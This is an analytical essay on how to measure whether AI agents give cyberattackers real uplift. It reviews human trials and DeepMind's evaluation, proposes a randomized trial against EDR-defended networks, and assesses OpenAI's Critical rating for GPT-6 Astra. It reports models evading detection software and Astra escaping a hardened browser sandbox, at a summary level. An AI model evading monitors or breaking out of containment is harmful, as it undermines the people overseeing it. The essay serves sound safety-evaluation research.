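Evidence about who gains most is mixed. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from the training company Hack The Box, compares teams in one of the company's competitions. In that competition, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*. Experienced teams were much more productive with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. RAND's trial showed the opposite pattern.

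The comparison wasn't randomised, so the experienced teams that used AI may have been better to begin with. Another possible explanation is that RAND's participants used chatbots, whereas directing an agent may require enough experience to notice when it is going wrong.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) uses a weaker design. It compares one novice using an agent with 29 people who had entered an earlier competition. The study lasted almost a year, and the novice practised on other challenges first. Even a very good result could have come from the practice or from unusual talent rather than the agent.

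Biology researchers have faced similar problems. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends keeping participants apart so that they can't copy each other, and says that groups with mixed abilities need much larger samples. It also assumes that most uplift studies will recruit college students, who tend to be motivated and familiar with AI. In a cyber trial, students could stand in for novices, but not for criminals who have spent years breaking into companies.

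All of these cyber studies used hacking challenges, not company networks with EDR and a SOC. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also point out that testing only attackers leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

### Where AI could make attacks cheaper

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that AI matters most where it greatly reduces the resources needed for a demanding stage of an attack. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take experts months. If AI did it in a day, many more groups could carry out the attack.

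They used more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat intelligence team, and other incident reports to choose common attack types, such as phishing and malware. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat against many targets. They then worked with outside organisations to build 50 new challenges that test whether a model can get through those bottlenecks.

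The 12,000 cases are good evidence of what attackers want from AI. In some, attackers asked for help understanding EDR software. But an attempt to use AI may fail, or may produce something the attacker could easily have found elsewhere, so the cases don't measure uplift.

Rodriguez and colleagues treat evasion as a separate skill, which few evaluations did at the time. In their evasion challenges, the model has to complete a task, such as finding a file, without being detected by monitoring software. The software is a simple detector in some challenges and an EDR product in others. The model can see how the detection works in only some of the challenges.

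An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now far behind the leading models, solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%). The table shows its success rates on the evasion challenges it solved.

| Detection | Model could see how it worked | Model could not see how it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detector, two tasks | 44–50% | 5–10% |
| EDR product, one task | 10% | 10% |

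Information about the simple detector seems to have helped the model a lot, so an attacker who can study a defence in advance may do much better than one who meets it for the first time. The model did no better with information about the EDR product, but a single task is too little to generalise from. The paper also contradicts itself on that task. It rates the version without information as Hard and lists it as solved, but reports elsewhere that the model solved none of the 12 Hard challenges.

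The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, which includes evasion, and about 6% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues think this is partly because the evasion tasks needed shorter sequences of commands. The higher score therefore doesn't mean evasion would be the easiest part of a real attack.

The framework includes the right quantities to measure, such as time, success rate and the expertise an attacker needs. But the published results mainly show how often the model solved the challenges. To measure uplift, researchers would need to test human attackers on the same bottleneck step of an attack, with and without the model, and compare these quantities.

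### A trial on protected networks

A better study would combine RAND's random assignment with commercial EDR products and working defenders. Researchers would recruit attackers at each skill level and randomly assign them to work with or without the AI system. Both groups would have the same objective, starting access, ordinary tools, time limit and budget. Nobody would attack the same network twice, because they would remember it. Experienced penetration testers could stand in for skilled criminals. State teams would be harder to represent, so results for them would be much less certain.

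The study should test several EDR products, each in its default configuration and in one tuned by an experienced customer. Comparing the results would show whether companies could remove the advantage AI gives attackers by changing the default settings, or would need other defences.

The SOC staff would agree to take part but wouldn't know when attacks would occur or which attackers had AI. Researchers would randomise the order of the attacks within small blocks of, for example, two attacks with AI and two without. A product update would then affect both groups about equally.

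Repeating an unchanged reference attack throughout the study would help track changes in the product's measured performance. Pass-or-fail results wouldn't be enough, because even a drop from six successes in the first eight runs to two in the last eight wouldn't be statistically significant (p = 0.13, Fisher's exact test). The time to the first alert and the number of alerts would reveal smaller changes. Because vendors can learn to recognise a repeated attack, faster detection wouldn't prove that the product had improved in general.

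The main outcome would be whether the attacker reached the objective before defenders contained the attack. An attacker who triggered an early alert but stole the target file a minute before defenders isolated the machine would count as successful.

Researchers would also record the time to detection and the time to the objective. The analysis should count attacks that were never detected as undetected up to the end of the observation period, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Suppose defenders detect all ten attacks in one group after two hours, but only two of ten in the other, both after one hour. An average over only the detected attacks would make the second group look easier to catch, although eight of its attacks went unnoticed.

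Cost matters because attackers can afford more failures when each attempt is cheap. If an agent spends $85 per attempt, roughly AISI's estimate for one long run, and succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $425. If a professional works 40 hours per attempt at $60 an hour and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs $6,000. The agent fails more often but is about 14 times cheaper per success, excluding the cost of infrastructure and of replacing access exposed by failed attempts.

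The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) recommends choosing the metrics and planning the analysis before a cyber test begins. This is important when a study has several outcomes. If researchers test four independent outcomes and AI affects none of them, they have about a 19% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95^4). They should name one main outcome in advance and publish the results for the others whether or not they are significant.

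### How many attacks the study needs

Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time without AI and 40% with it. The usual standards are a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real (80% power). The required number of attacks in each group is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

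where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. For 20% and 40%, the top of the fraction is about 3.25 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 82 attacks per group. Smaller differences require many more. The times in the table assume one to two hours per attack, as in Prinos and Brush's study, with attacks running day and night on one range.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Attacks per group | Total attacks | Time on one range |
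|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 23 | 46 | 2–4 days |
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 164 | 7–14 days |
| 20% | 30% | 294 | 588 | 25–49 days |

A product could change even within the 7 to 14 days estimated for the middle row, and that estimate allows no time for cleanup between attacks. Long attacks would also take longer than this. At 15.4 hours each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, 164 attacks would take about 15 weeks. Human attackers working eight-hour sessions would need 164 working days.

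These numbers cover only one comparison. Splitting 164 attacks across three products in two configurations each would leave about 27 per combination, enough to estimate the average uplift across all six but not the uplift for each. Estimating each separately would require 984 attacks, and doing so for three levels of attacker would require 2,952.

Running copies of the same network in parallel could save researchers time, but it wouldn't show whether the results apply to other networks, because every attack would face the same layout, passwords and defenders. If each network receives m attacks, and the outcomes of two attacks on the same network have a correlation of ρ, then n total attacks give about as much information about the general success rate as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 100 attacks on one network give about as much information as five independent attacks,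 while ten attacks on each of ten networks give about as much as 36.

Testing both groups on the same network removes part of this problem, because an easy network helps both groups. But AI may help more on some networks than on others. Suppose uplift averages 20 points across networks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for the average uplift.

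| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 82 attacks per group on one network | ±24 points |
| 1,000 attacks per group on one network | ±20 points |
| 82 attacks per group, spread over ten networks | ±15 points |

Spreading the attacks over ten networks is therefore more informative than making 12 times as many attacks on one. It also helps keep the defenders unaware. On a single network, 164 attacks in two weeks would be about 12 a day, and any SOC would soon expect the next one. Over ten networks and eight weeks, each SOC would face about two a week. The product would have more time to change over the longer period, but the random order of the attacks would keep those changes from favouring either group.

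### The evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating

Developers currently make decisions on much less evidence than such a study would provide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

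- It can, "without human intervention", build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's cyber threshold doesn't specify a success rate or which defences make a target hardened, and it doesn't require a comparison with attackers who lack the model. OpenAI defines its High level for biology by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For cyber, it makes a similar comparison only earlier, when deciding which kinds of risk to track.

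A threshold defined in terms of uplift also needs to specify how much uplift is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a threshold that refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker but gives no figure for what counts as material, so a reader can't tell whether the 18-point increase among RAND's novices would qualify.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model. OpenAI's evidence included Astra's results on ExploitBench and on the set of newer vulnerabilities, where Astra also found and used two zero-day flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from ordinary user rights to full control.

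This is good evidence for the first condition, though the announcement doesn't fully establish it. The condition refers to many critical systems, but OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also doesn't say how much the experts helped Astra. Its summary describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker claim than "without human intervention". OpenAI may have more evidence that it didn't include.

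The announcement contains much less evidence for the second condition. It reports no attack on a network with EDR or a responding SOC, and Irregular's outside evaluation found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A model needs to meet only one condition to receive the rating, so the rating can be correct without being evidence that Astra can get past EDR and reach an objective before defenders respond.

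### Acting before operational proof

OpenAI began taking precautions before it had assigned the rating. In August, it said preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites this evidence and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. OpenAI says it had also introduced stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's actions by launch.

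The best argument for acting early is that operational evidence may arrive too late. RAND finished its human trial in January 2026 and published the results in May, but by April agents could solve every challenge. A developer that had waited for the trial would have learned how much the previous year's chatbots helped. Delay matters more for an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall it if a later study finds substantial uplift.

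The possible harm may also justify acting on weak evidence. OpenAI's framework covers harms such as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For example, a delay that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of $200 billion in damage by more than half a percentage point. Proof from real attacks would come only after those attacks had harmed someone, and the framework notes that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

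EDR is also only one of the defences that matter. A model that can find zero-day flaws in common software endangers machines without an EDR sensor, even if it fails in a trial on EDR-protected networks.

But people can also use the same calculation to argue against early action, because nobody knows how much a particular precaution lowers the chance of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* criticizes thresholds that measure capability alone, because developers who don't measure the risk can't show that their safeguards reduce it enough.

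Precautions also hinder defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first, and initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. A hospital might therefore be unable to use the model to find its own weaknesses, while attackers use open-weight models that are only months behind. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, restricting it could make successful attacks more common, and a test that measures only attackers can't rule this out.

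Vague thresholds also leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Two companies could make opposite decisions about similar models and both say they had followed their own rules. One might delay a useful model because it broke into a hardened browser, while the other might release its model because nobody had shown it could defeat a well-defended network.

Early action is easiest to justify when a developer can easily reverse it, as with a short delay, closer monitoring or limited access for a few weeks. Permanent restrictions need better evidence, as does any claim that a model makes attackers more successful against EDR. A developer could restrict a model because of its exploit results and start a trial on protected networks at the same time. It could also publish in advance what would change its decision. For example, it might widen access if skilled attackers gained less than five points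 in success rate and saved little time or money, and keep the restrictions if they gained more than 20 points. A trial of 164 attacks could support keeping the restrictions but would be too small to support widening access, because its margin of error would be much larger than five points.
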